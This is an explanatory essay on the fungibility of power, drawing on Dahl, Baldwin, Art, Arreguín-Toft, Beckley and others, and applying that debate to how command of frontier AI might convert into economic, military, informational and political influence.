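# How far command of AI converts into economic, military, informational and political power

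## What power, power resources and fungibility mean

Fungibility is how easily a resource useful in one area can be used in others. Political scientists use the word mainly when arguing about states, such as whether a large army helps a government win trade concessions or whether oil revenue buys military strength. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments that command the most capable AI systems may want to turn them into income, weapons, public persuasion or control over how a state runs. People who have money or public office may want to use these to gain command of AI. How well conversion works in either direction depends on the steps between having the resource and changing what somebody does.

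Eighteenth-century European writers treated a state's power as the sum of a few measurable factors, such as population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin's survey of the field, describes how scholars in several disciplines came to treat power as a relation between actors instead during the second half of the twentieth century. Many specialists in international relations still add up the factors.

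### Power as a relation

The most widely accepted definition of power comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 paper *The Concept of Power*, which proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who turns traffic off its usual route has power over the drivers. A man on a street corner who silently commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

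Dahl also gave a classroom example that illustrates all five dimensions Baldwin lists: scope, domain, weight, costs and means. A professor wants a student, Jones, to read a certain book over the holidays. The chance that Jones reads it is about 1 in 100 if the professor says nothing or asks politely, and about 99 in 100 if the professor threatens to fail him.

Scope is the behaviour that A affects, here Jones's holiday reading. The professor probably can't influence how Jones votes. Domain is the set of people whom A affects. It might be Jones alone or everyone enrolled in the course, but it excludes students in another department, whom the professor can't fail. The means is the threat, which relies on the professor's right to fail students. Dahl calls that right the base of the power.

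Weight is the probability of success, and Dahl gives it a simple formula:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds when A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does the same thing when A does not. For the professor's threat, M is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. For the polite request it is zero, so by this measure the professor has no power over Jones. M can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a father whose requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming when the boy would otherwise have stayed at home.

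Both sides have something to lose. Jones loses part of his holiday. The professor may face a complaint and, if Jones refuses, has to fail him. Some theorists credit an actor with more power when it gets its way with little sacrifice of its own, and some also do so when the other side gives up a lot to comply.

These dimensions do not add up to a single score. Dahl could, with near certainty, get each of ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought it was impossible to say which had more power, because no valid method combines the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability on one scale. For the same reason, any claim that a technology company is now "more powerful" than a government needs to specify over whom and in what.

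Baldwin counts beliefs, preferences and expectations as behaviour, so persuasion is a form of power under this definition. Power may also benefit the person influenced.

The realist scholar John Mearsheimer objects that a relational definition of power allows an analyst to measure power only after the outcome is known. Baldwin replies that estimating it in advance is difficult but possible, provided the analyst states who is trying to get whom to do what. *Power analysis* (Guzzini 2010) raises a more awkward problem. If every assessment has to consider the values and circumstances of the particular people involved, the result may be many small studies and no view of who governs overall. The practical answer is to use categories that are narrow enough to check against events but wide enough to allow some comparison between cases, such as "what customers spend" or "whether a rival government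 withdraws its troops".

### Holding a resource and having influence

A power resource is anything that can help an actor influence others in a given situation, such as money, weapons, information or AI. Dahl describes the base of power as inert, meaning that somebody has to exploit it before anyone else's behaviour changes. A country can therefore have a great deal of a resource but little influence over a particular issue. The resource may not suit the contest, though observers often blame a lack of skill or will. Baldwin compares the analyst to someone asked whether an architect has enough materials, who should first find out whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

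Whether a resource gives power depends as much on the other party's values as on the task. Guzzini retells an example in which a sentry points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder stops, the gun seems to have worked. But he may be a soldier himself who stops because soldiers obey sentries, in which case the gun made no difference. If he wants to die, the threat gives the sentry no hold over him, and if the sentry fires, the intruder has got the sentry to do what the intruder wanted.

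A resource can also harm its holder. In an earlier article, *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin points out that threatening the voters of New Haven with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a mayoral election. Similarly, a company might use an AI system to cut costs and then lose customers who dislike dealing with a machine.

### Two routes from one use to another

Money in a market economy is the standard example of a fungible resource, and scholars have long disputed how far political power resembles it. Even money has limits of scope and domain. Baldwin's *Money and Power* mentions a traveller who tries to put an American quarter into a French vending machine, and things most people cannot buy at any price, such as atomic bombs and certain kinds of friendship.

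A resource can reach a new area by direct use, which means applying the resource itself there. A general-purpose AI model that plans delivery routes for a haulage firm can also write the firm's advertisements, without anyone having to sell anything or build a different machine. Few expensive assets are this flexible, but the flexibility applies only to the model's output. The lorries still have to run on time, and people have to read the advertisements and buy something, before the model has changed anyone's behaviour.

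The alternative is to exchange the resource for another one that works in the new area. A developer can sell access to its model and spend the income on a factory, a newspaper or a team of lobbyists. Baldwin distinguishes direct from indirect exchange. If the developer gives a ministry free use of the model in return for a building permit, the exchange is direct. This is barter, and each side has to want what the other offers. Charging subscription fees is indirect exchange, because the developer accepts money in order to spend it later, and whoever it then buys from need not want AI.

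One resource can be exchanged for another only if the other is for sale. Baldwin observes that the owner of an oil field can easily convert it into a factory, whereas a state that can deter a nuclear attack will struggle to convert that ability into leadership of the Third World. Factories can be bought, but that kind of leadership depends on other governments agreeing to follow.

Converting a resource into another kind of power also usually loses some of its value. In the strict sense that Guzzini gives, a good is fungible if another of the same kind can freely replace it without any loss of value. Few political resources meet that definition, and most are fungible only to a degree.

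### What to ask of a conversion

Conversion is the series of steps that turns one resource into another, or into a change in what somebody does. Suppose a developer earns money by selling access to a model and wants a town council to approve a data centre that the council would otherwise refuse. The answers to four questions show how much the developer can achieve with its resource.

- **How much does it gain per unit?** The total is a poor guide. Rich people can buy more than poor people, but, as Baldwin remarks, a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. The useful figure is how much each additional dollar spent on roads or jobs for the town raises the chance of approval, and that figure may drop to nothing once the councillors who care about roads and jobs are already in favour.

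- **How long does it take?** Subscription income arrives every month. Hearings and appeals may go on for a year or more, and construction starts only afterwards. Baldwin includes the speed with which B complies among the things that an analyst can measure.

- **What is lost on the way?** The developer pays for computing, electricity and staff before it has any profit to spend, and then pays taxes and lawyers. It may also use up goodwill that it needs for its next application.

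- **Who can block it?** The council can vote no, residents can go to court, and the electricity network may have no spare capacity. The number of options open to B matters too, since a council with three other investors waiting can afford to refuse.

Friction is any physical, legal or social condition that makes a conversion slower, more expensive or incomplete. In the town, the limits of the network are a physical friction, planning law is a legal one, and the neighbours' opposition to the building is a social one.

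### Economic, military, informational and political power

The division of power into four kinds descends from one in the sociologist Michael Mann's history *The Sources of Social Power*, whose first volume appeared in 1986. Mann distinguished ideological, economic, military and political sources of power. He separated military from political power because the same people do not always control both armed force and the central state that regulates a territory.

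Economic power is the ability to change behaviour by supplying or withholding money, goods or work. Military power changes behaviour through organised violence or the threat of it. Informational power changes behaviour by shaping what people know, believe or pay attention to. It replaces Mann's category of ideological power and covers facts and secrets as well as systems of belief. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind a population, or to get those who hold public authority to decide in one's favour.

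Political power includes administrative control, which is the capacity to have decisions carried out by registering people, collecting taxes, inspecting premises and issuing or refusing licences. A parliament that passes a new tax will collect very little without records and officials. An employer that uses software to monitor and schedule its staff has a similar capacity, but without the legal authority of a state.

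The four labels describe how an actor exerts influence, not what the influence is for. A government that cuts off grain exports to make a neighbour change its foreign policy is using economic power for a political purpose. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), a proposal for AI governance, instead divides power into five kinds: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. To judge by the names, epistemic and narrative power both fall within informational power, and authoritative power is close to political power.

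### Frontier AI and who commands it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so which models count changes as developers release new ones. Such a model consists largely of numerical values, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on very large amounts of data. The weights are a computer file that is cheap to copy, but running them is expensive because every answer takes computing time on specialised chips. These chips are usually in a data centre that needs a large and steady supply of electricity, cooling and people to maintain it. An organisation with the weights but no chips could do very little with them, and the number of chips limits how many tasks the model can work on at once.

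Command of AI is the practical ability to decide what an AI system does. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would object to part of this definition. They argue that some AI systems already function as actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, because others have to adjust to their outputs and cannot easily avoid them. This is a claim about how institutions work and does not imply that the systems are conscious. Dahl, by contrast, confined power to relations among people and the groups they form. The newer argument is right that people depend on these systems, but in one of its own examples a bank freezes an account after its fraud-detection software raises an alarm, and somebody at the bank chose that software and could replace it. It therefore still matters who can redirect or switch off a system, even where nobody can do so quickly.

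An owner has the widest command of an AI model, because it holds the weights and can retrain the model, set the terms of use or withdraw the product. An owner that rents its data centres still depends on the company that leases them. Formal position can also be misleading about who has power. Dahl describes a corporation whose president announces every new policy and is obeyed at once, but an investigator finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him beforehand.

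A customer chooses the tasks, within the owner's terms and only while the owner keeps supplying the service. The owner can raise the price, refuse certain requests or close the account. Customers are in a stronger position when they download a model with published weights, because they can run it on their own machines and no supplier can switch it off.

A government may be an ordinary customer of the company that owns a model, though with a larger contract. It can also command the owner by passing laws, forbidding exports or, at the extreme, taking over the company. This lets it influence uses of the model that no customer could dictate, but only indirectly, since the owner's engineers still have to do the work, and only where its law applies. To direct a foreign company's model, it first has to influence the company or the government of the country where the company operates.

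## The debate over whether military force works across issues

Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a large army helps a government negotiate over tariffs, exchange rates and fishing rights. Much of the disagreement goes back to a comparison between power and money.

### Power as the money of politics

In 1963 the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch developed the familiar comparison between power and money into a theory. Parsons described power as a medium that circulates through a political system much as money circulates through an economy. Deutsch described it as a currency that makes it easier for rulers to exchange enforceable decisions for dependable support. If they were right, a state could use its power on any issue, and military strength would also matter in a dispute over interest rates.

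Baldwin replied in 1971 that political power corresponds to purchasing power rather than to money. Money is something a buyer holds, whereas purchasing power is a relation in which a seller hands over goods. The political counterparts of money are resources such as soldiers and votes, and none of them does everything that money does.

Money is both a standard of value, which people use to state prices, and a medium of exchange, which they accept in order to spend later. Baldwin argues that the standard has to come first. Without money, an economy with 500,000 goods and services would need an exchange rate for every pair of them, or about 125 billion rates. Once people agree to price everything in gold, rice or beads, something can circulate as money. In politics, people can count soldiers, tanks and votes as easily as dollars, but they have no agreed standard for comparing their value, such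 as how many votes a tank is worth.

The closest political equivalents of money that Baldwin could find were the symbols of lawful office, such as titles, uniforms and votes. When the townspeople in a western pin a sheriff's badge on John Wayne, he can give orders that he couldn't give before. But the badge doesn't let him set a tax, and it probably gives him no authority in the next county. Baldwin suspected that such limits were a good thing. In a totalitarian state, membership of the ruling party may bring power in shops, in homes and on the street. Constitutional governments keep each office within narrow limits, so some of the difficulty of converting one kind of power into another is deliberate.

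Parsons and Deutsch also gave military force a special place. They thought it backs power as gold backs paper money, mostly held in reserve but available for a showdown. Baldwin thought this analogy rested on popular mistakes about both gold and force. Gold stopped being legal tender in the United States in 1933, but Americans kept accepting dollars. Gold and force are both worth what people think they are worth, which varies by place and time, so a theory can't assume that either has a fixed role.

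He was more interested in Parsons's comparison between politics and banking, although he warned that it needed great care. When banks keep a fifth of their deposits in reserve and lend out the rest, much of the lent money returns to banks as new deposits, so an initial deposit of $10 million can support $40 million of new loans. Politicians similarly use general support from voters to make more commitments than they could honour at once, which works until too many people demand delivery together. The comparison also fits military guarantees, since one army can reassure several allies as long as they do not all need it at once.

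### Why balance-of-power theory needs a total

The balance of power is the idea that states tend to combine against whichever state or alliance threatens to become too strong. To judge which side is stronger, someone has to combine tanks, factories, people and territory into a single figure. Realists, who explain world politics mainly through competition between states for power, also assume that each state tries to gain power relative to the others. Guzzini points out that this assumption needs a common measure too.

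A small example shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose state A has 1,000 tanks and one oil field, and state B has 500 tanks and three oil fields. If one oil field is worth v tanks, the totals are:

A = 1,000 + v

B = 500 + 3v

A is stronger if v is less than 250, and B is stronger if v is more than 250. Counting the tanks more carefully would not settle which is stronger, because there is no price that gives the value of v.

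The French sociologist Raymond Aron made this objection in 1962. According to Guzzini, Aron accepted that economists can put people's competing wishes on one scale, because people already use money to trade one thing off against another. Governments have no such common measure. Even weapons of mass destruction may do little to get another state to change its monetary policy.

Realists answered that diplomats have repeatedly agreed on rough measures of power, so power differs from money only in degree. They have a point about the history, but an agreed measure is a convention, and any government that dislikes the result can dispute it. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, replied to Aron in 1990. Guzzini (2009), in *On the measure of power and the power of measure in International Relations*, finds his reply insufficient because it treats the missing measure as a problem that better theory could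 solve. Money measures wealth because people use it to buy things, and no theorist can create the equivalent practice among states.

If state A has more tanks and more oil fields than state B, A ranks higher whatever the value of v. The realist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States had a decisive lead of this kind in economic, military, technological and geopolitical terms. Guzzini objects that such a ranking describes only what each state holds. The United States cannot use its forces against friends in the same way as against enemies, so those forces may not count as the same resource in its dealings with friends.

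### Keohane and Nye on separate issue areas

The American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed the case that military force does not work on every issue in their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*. They described a relationship they called "complex interdependence", in which officials, companies and private citizens of different countries deal with one another through many channels, security does not automatically come first on the agenda, and governments do not use force against each other. Relations among wealthy democracies come closest to this description.

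Under these conditions, a strong navy is of little use to a government in a dispute over fish. Threatening to attack would be disproportionate and would endanger trade, investment and cooperation that matter more. The outcome therefore depends on resources specific to the issue, such as who controls the fishing grounds and who buys the catch, so a country may be strong on one issue and weak on another. Linkage, which means making conduct on one issue conditional on concessions in another, is also harder than it looks, because domestic groups resist having their interests traded away for somebody else's. Keohane and Nye did not claim that force had lost its importance between hostile states.

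Baldwin reached a similar conclusion in 1979. The American failure in Southeast Asia and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had persuaded him that his colleagues were overestimating how widely power resources could be used.

Treating issue areas as separate makes linkage between them hard to explain in general terms. To predict when pressure over troops will produce a concession over trade, a theory would need some rate of exchange between the two. Guzzini finds Keohane and Nye's reasoning circular here, because the lack of such a rate is the reason for treating the issues as separate. A researcher can still study whether a particular government gave way on trade because it wanted protection, but could infer little from the result about what a different government would do.

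### Art's defence of force

The best-known reply, Art's *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), argued that military power affects issues that have nothing to do with fighting, through spillover and linkage. Spillover occurs when military power used for security changes conditions in another area as a side effect, without any bargain. Linkage is a deliberate bargain in which a state offers or withholds military help to get something else.

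The Persian Gulf provides examples of both spillover and linkage. *Evaluating the Fungibility of Information Power* (2012), a blog post from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises the argument that the United States has gained economically from its ability to protect the region. If a naval patrol keeps a strait open, importers get their oil whether or not they have promised anything in return, which is spillover. The American arrangement with Saudi Arabia is an example of linkage, because the regime receives physical protection in exchange for economic benefits to the United States.

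Norrlof (2024) describes one such bargain, which a US Treasury team negotiated during a four-day stop in Jeddah to discourage the Saudis from using oil as an economic weapon. The United States would buy Saudi oil and supply military aid and equipment, and the Saudis would invest their oil income in US government bonds. The agreement stayed secret until Bloomberg reported on a diplomatic cable about it in 2016.

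This is good evidence that a government can combine military help and finance in one deal, but weaker evidence of how much the military help achieved. The Americans also promised to buy oil, so military aid was not the only inducement, and the Saudis had to invest their income somewhere. Dahl's definition requires knowing how many more bonds the Saudis bought than they would have bought without the military aid, and the terms of the deal do not show that.

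The exchange with the Saudis also resembles barter more than a purchase. Baldwin objected when Parsons and Deutsch treated an exchange of general support for general leadership as more advanced than barter. He argued that swapping a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods is still barter, just on a larger scale. Military protection was useful in Jeddah because the Saudi rulers wanted it, and the Treasury could not have passed on a Saudi promise to a third country as payment for something else.

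Bargains of this kind also give the weaker party influence. Baldwin notes that if Robinson Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, he can pull Friday around more easily, but Friday can also pull him. His real-world example was Vietnam, where military involvement increased both American influence over Vietnamese policy and Vietnamese influence over American policy. A protector that comes to rely on its client's oil or bond purchases similarly gives the client influence over it.

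Spillover also has limits. CNAS notes that force is often extremely expensive, and distinguishes shaping security in a region from producing a particular political result inside a country. Warships can keep a sea lane open without the consent of the people who live along it, but changing how those people govern themselves requires their cooperation, or at least that of someone powerful among them.

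Later critics have gone further. In *Phantom empire*, Hanania (2021) counts more than 225,000 American troops and defence personnel stationed abroad and argues that the United States cannot use them to achieve its geopolitical aims. His publisher, Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, repeated part of the argument in *Grand strategy the limits of military force* (2025), which blames the failures of American policy after the Cold War on overconfidence about turning military means into political ends. If Hanania is right, linkage works much less well than Art believed, because host governments take the protection and then do as they please. His argument weakens the case for spillover less, because shipping may benefit from a naval presence even if no host government changes its policies.

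The debate is difficult partly because "force" covers very different activities. Project Syndicate's commentary *Is Military Power Becoming Obsolete* observes that military resources have uses besides fighting and threatening to fight. A government may want protection, officer training or aircraft from an ally badly enough to give something in return. A country can therefore exchange military services to its friends for other things it wants quite easily, while threatening those same friends with force can be almost useless in a trade dispute.

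### The 1999 exchange and the question of quantity

In 1999, *Security Studies*, which had published the 1996 article, printed Baldwin's *Force, fungibility, and influence*, followed by Art's rejoinder, *Force and fungibility reconsidered*. One disputed point was whether fungibility grows with a state's power. Art had suggested in 1996 that it does, and Waltz took the same view in 2000. If they are right, military force might be a good tool in trade talks for a superpower but a poor one for a small state.

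Baldwin answers with his remark about the rich person's dollar. Fungibility concerns how many uses a given amount of a resource has. A superpower can influence more governments on more issues than a small state because it has more force to use, not because each unit of its force has more uses. He thinks the claim rests either on a confused idea of fungibility or on a logic that nobody has yet spelled out.

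One candidate for the missing logic is that some uses of military force require a minimum amount of it. A state with a carrier group can keep a distant sea lane open and offer protection to oil exporters, which gives it a way into bargains about oil and finance that a state with three patrol boats does not have. A state with large forces can also spare some of them for these purposes without leaving its own borders unguarded. Both effects are plausible, and they matter for predicting what a very strong state could do.

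They do not prove the general claim, though, which requires each additional unit of force to have more effect on other issues as the total rises. The opposite can easily happen. Once an ally feels safe, another division on its soil gives it no further reason to make concessions on trade. Baldwin is right about the definition, and the evidence for thresholds has to come from particular cases.

Guzzini places Art among the realists who think fungibility is a smaller problem than their critics assume, and judges that none of them really answered Aron or Baldwin. This seems fair as a verdict on balance-of-power theory, which adds up national power and so needs an exchange rate between tanks and oil fields. Pointing to oil and finance in the Gulf does not provide one.

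The verdict is too harsh if it means that force never works outside its own area. Spillover and linkage can both occur without any common measure, just as two farmers can swap a pig for a cart without knowing the price of either. Even Baldwin treated fungibility as a matter of degree. He recommended low fungibility as the most useful working assumption for analysts over the following decade, because he thought they usually assumed too much. The remaining disagreement is about how large and how reliable the effects are, which a few well-known cases cannot settle.

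### What each side would have to show about AI

Baldwin suggested ranking power resources by how likely they are to work in most situations, on most people and for most kinds of behaviour. He expected to find money, time, information and a reputation for making credible threats or promises near the top, and hula hoops, smog and two-headed goats near the bottom. He added that no political resource works nearly as widely as money.

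AI resembles both time and information in some ways. A model that drafts in an hour what used to take an official a week frees most of that week for other work, and a model that summarises thousands of documents gives its user information that would otherwise be too expensive to collect. This is a reason to expect AI to rank fairly high, but it is not yet evidence of influence. A company might use the same model to write software, translate contracts and search for new drugs and still be unable to change any regulator's mind.

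Information may be a less encouraging comparison for AI than its high ranking suggests. CNAS considered whether information power, which includes espionage, deception and attacks on computer networks, is fungible in the way Art thought military force was. It concluded that information can add a good deal to military and financial power but is much weaker at linking issues. Information usually has to be combined with another resource. Soviet deception helped destroy a German army in Belorussia in 1944, but only because a very large Soviet army was there to attack. AI may be similar, in which case most of the influence would go to actors who already have money, troops or public office.

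In one respect, AI is closer to military protection than to shared secrets. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access, much as an ally can withdraw its troops, whereas a government cannot take back a secret it has shared. The company can use the threat of cutting off access to bargain for as long as the customer has no good alternative.

Showing that AI works across issues as Art believed force does would require cases of spillover or linkage. In a case of spillover, a government might treat a developer leniently in a competition inquiry because its ministries depend on the developer's model, even though the developer never mentioned the subject. In a case of linkage, the developer might refuse to renew the ministries' contract until the inquiry ended. In both cases, there would have to be good reason to think that the government would otherwise have acted differently.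 Similar cases would also be needed with other governments and on other issues, since a single success might depend on one ministry having no other supplier.

One failed attempt at influence is weak evidence for a sceptic who follows Baldwin, because even money sometimes fails to buy what its owner wants. A better test keeps the amount of AI the same and changes the issue or the people to be influenced. If a developer can get better terms from its customers but nothing from courts, voters or the operator of an electricity grid, then its AI is fungible across tasks but not across kinds of power. Anyone who claims that more capable AI will convert into power more easily needs to explain why, which Art and Waltz did not do when they made the same claim about force.

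## Why actors rich in resources fail to prevail

Forecasts of who will win a dispute usually start by comparing each side's soldiers, money or territory. They fail so often that in 1979 Baldwin named the problem the "paradox of unrealized power". For example, the United States lost in Vietnam to a much poorer country, Arab governments defied Washington, and Israel greatly influenced American foreign policy despite its size.

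### Two explanations for the same defeat

One explanation is conversion failure, in which the actor had what it needed but lacked the skill or will to use it, as when generals handle their tanks badly or a president loses his nerve. The alternative is that the resource never suited the contest. Baldwin compares this to holding a great bridge hand in a game of poker. When North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in 1968, the United States had planes loaded with nuclear weapons. These may have helped to deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing a ship at short notice.

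These explanations lead to different advice. If an actor failed through lack of skill or will, better leaders could have won with the same resources, so the remedy is training or resolve. If the resource was unsuitable, better leaders would also have failed unless they had found a different resource or given up the goal.

Conversion failure is the more tempting explanation because it lets analysts defend their original forecast. After Vietnam, some scholars argued that the United States had lacked the will to use its resources. Guzzini points out that this argument treats defeat as evidence of unused strength. The same reasoning can reconcile any outcome with any ranking of power, because analysts can credit the stronger side's wins to its strength and blame its losses on timid leaders. Baldwin imagines an analyst who can't understand how a country with so many two-headed goats could have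 lost the Third World War, and who blames its leaders.

Skill and will affect results. Baldwin treats skill as one more resource and wants analysts to estimate from the start how likely an actor is to use its resources with competence and commitment. An analyst might judge this from how an army performs in exercises or how a parliament votes on war funding. If the forecast then fails, the analyst has to admit a mistake.

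Attributing a defeat to unsuitable resources can be just as empty. Anyone can say afterward that the loser had the wrong resources for that enemy in that month, but this explanation doesn't help predict other outcomes. Guzzini's worry about a pile of small studies applies here. Keohane tried to avoid the problem by giving power a secondary role and predicting governments' choices from their interests, expectations and values, but this approach allows only limited predictions.

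Baldwin's answer draws on the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout. They accepted that nobody could assess every country in every imaginable situation, but saw no need to. An analyst can ignore remote possibilities, such as a military confrontation between Canada and the United States, and study the few situations that seem likely to matter. Wars between a large state and a much smaller one are one such situation, and there have been enough of them to tally.

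### When strong states lose wars

In his 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack argued that the larger state in such wars cares less about winning because only the smaller state's survival is at stake. When the war goes badly, a tired public or a rival elite in the larger state forces its leaders to stop before they have won. Mack thought this had happened to the United States in Vietnam.

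Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tested a rival explanation on wars fought between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War data set, a standard list used in conflict research. He measured each side's material power by multiplying its armed forces by its population. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965 the calculation is:

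(½ × 2.5 million troops × 194 million people) ÷ (0.256 million troops × 19 million people) ≈ 50

The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars despite being outmatched by at least five to one, and its share of victories rose over time. Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack's theory has trouble explaining this rise, because unequal power should make the stakes about equally unequal in every period. He also doubts that strong states care as little about the outcome as Mack supposed. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa partly because it believed that its empire depended on India, and that the route to India depended on the Cape.

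His own explanation is that results depend on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight. An indirect strategy attacks the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, meaning systematic violations of the laws of war, above all against civilians. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage and it should win quickly. If the approaches differ, the war drags on, and the political pressure that Mack described builds up because the stronger side's public expected a quick victory.

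The results fit this pattern. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the wars in which their approaches differed. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average, and opposite-approach wars lasted 4.86 years. The share of opposite-approach wars grew from 5.9 percent in 1800–1849 to 22.2 percent in 1950–1998.

The theory explains fewer of the upsets than these percentages suggest. Arreguín-Toft's figures for each half-century imply that the two sides' approaches differed in only about 22 of 170 wars. The weaker side won about 14 of those, but it also won about 36 of the other wars, which the theory predicts it would lose. A mismatch of approaches therefore makes an upset much more likely, but most upsets happened without one.

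Some of his coding decisions also favour the theory. He classed a bombing campaign as barbarism if, among other things, the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own damage assessments had cast doubt on the bombing. This makes a failing campaign more likely to count as barbarism, an indirect approach, which he expects to fail against a direct defence.

Vietnam is more informative than the totals because Arreguín-Toft divides it into four contests, all involving the same two main opponents.

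| Contest | American approach | Opposing approach | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct (fighters and anti-aircraft missiles) | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Search-and-destroy missions in the South | Direct | Indirect (guerrilla warfare) | Guerrillas |
| Forced resettlement, and killing of Viet Cong leaders under the Phoenix programme | Indirect | Indirect (guerrilla warfare) | United States |

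The United States had about the same advantage in people and troops in all four contests, so that advantage can't explain why it won two and lost two. This is good evidence that the value of a resource depends on the contest.

Even the American successes did not make North Vietnam do what Washington wanted. In Arreguín-Toft's view, US forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. Hanoi then withdrew some troops, reduced the fighting and waited, confident that American voters would eventually bring their army home.

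Torture helped the French defeat insurgents quickly in the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but it made Algeria harder to keep. When the public learned of the torture, opposition to the war grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, and the French left in 1962.

### Skill that an analyst can see beforehand

Arreguín-Toft argues that armies have limited choice of strategy because their forces, equipment and training are closely integrated and "not fungible". The US Army had prepared for a land war in Europe and could not turn into a counter-insurgency force in a few months. The US Marines had some success placing small units in villages alongside local militia, but the method was slow. Whether a defeat was due to poor skill in choosing a strategy or to unsuitable resources therefore depends partly on the period considered, because a government can change its army's training over ten years but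 not in time for next month's battle.

Stephen Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* gives the most developed account of military skill in conventional battles. Biddle argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that troops who move in the open in large groups do not survive. Armies cope through what he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, advance in small groups while others fire to keep the defenders' heads down, and combine infantry, artillery and tanks. Defenders arrange their positions in layers and hold back reserves. These methods are hard to learn, and many armies never master them.

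Biddle chose battles whose outcomes differed from what numbers or technology would predict. In March 1918 German troops broke through British lines in France, although earlier attackers with a greater advantage had failed. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen, in Normandy, with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but could not break through a deep defence.

This kind of evidence avoids Guzzini's objection, because an observer can check before any battle whether an army trains its units to disperse and use cover. But it explains only who takes or holds ground, and Hanoi's decision to wait after 1969 did not depend on how well American infantry used cover.

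### Gross and net resources

A different response to failed forecasts is to measure resources better. Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, published one of the more ambitious attempts in the 1970s. He scored forty countries with the formula:

perceived power = (critical mass + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + will)

Cline's "critical mass" combined population and territory. He scored the United States at 35 overall and the Soviet Union at 67.5, partly because he gave American strategy 0.3 and Soviet strategy 0.8. He did at least include will in the estimate beforehand. Baldwin objects that the scores do not measure what either country could get anyone to do.

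Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, finds a different fault in such indexes. They usually rely on gross indicators, such as population or gross domestic product (GDP), and leave out what a country has to spend on its own people and territory. A large population supplies workers and soldiers, but it also needs food, policing and services. Gross indicators therefore exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. Beckley recommends measuring net resources, or what remains after these costs. As a rough proxy, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head.

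Two invented countries show how this can reverse a ranking. Country A has 1 billion people and a GDP of $4 trillion, or $4,000 per head. Country B has 50 million people and a GDP of $3 trillion, or $60,000 per head. A has the larger economy and twenty times the population. On Beckley's proxy the scores are:

A = 4 trillion × 4,000 = 16 quadrillion

B = 3 trillion × 60,000 = 180 quadrillion

B now leads by about eleven to one. It might really be stronger, because if each person costs $3,000 a year in food, policing and basic services, A has $1 trillion left over and B has $2.85 trillion. B still leads, but by less than three to one, so the proxy may rank countries better than it measures the gaps between them. The proxy equals GDP squared divided by population, so doubling the population at the same GDP halves the score.

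Beckley reports that net measures predict the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross ones. They also improved the statistical fit in most of the studies he re-examined, which were published in leading journals over the previous five years. The improved fit is weaker support than the record on wars, because a model can closely match data that researchers already had and still predict new cases badly.

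Net measurement corrects an error, but it still gives each country a single total. The United States was larger and richer per head than North Vietnam, so Beckley's proxy would also have pointed to the wrong winner in that war. Net measurement is most useful when two states compete in many areas over a long period and their surplus resources matter more than any single contest.

### What a forecast about AI has to name

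A count of AI chips is a gross indicator in Beckley's sense. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and needs 90,000 to serve its existing customers, while another has 40,000 and needs 20,000. The smaller developer has twice as many chips free for a new purpose. An analyst comparing what the two could do with their free chips would also have to subtract the costs of electricity, staff and replacing old hardware.

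A benchmark score, a model's result on a fixed set of test problems, is also a gross measure, in a slightly different sense. It measures performance before anyone has paid to run the model at scale, fitted it into an organisation's work or persuaded other people to act on its output.

Even a perfect net figure would not show whom the developer can influence. Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, proposes asking how effective an instrument is likely to be, for which goals and targets, at what cost, and compared with what other instruments. He meant these questions to apply to any actor's attempts at influence, so they can be asked about an AI company as well as a government.

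It is easy to forget to compare an instrument of power with its alternatives. Baldwin cites an estimate that economic sanctions work about 35 percent of the time. Many people consider that poor, but a baseball player who gets a hit in 35 percent of his attempts is very good, and nobody has comparable figures for force, diplomacy or propaganda. Similarly, if a company learned that an AI-assisted lobbying campaign succeeds one time in three, it would still need to know how often ordinary lobbyists succeed and what they charge before deciding whether to pay for the campaign.

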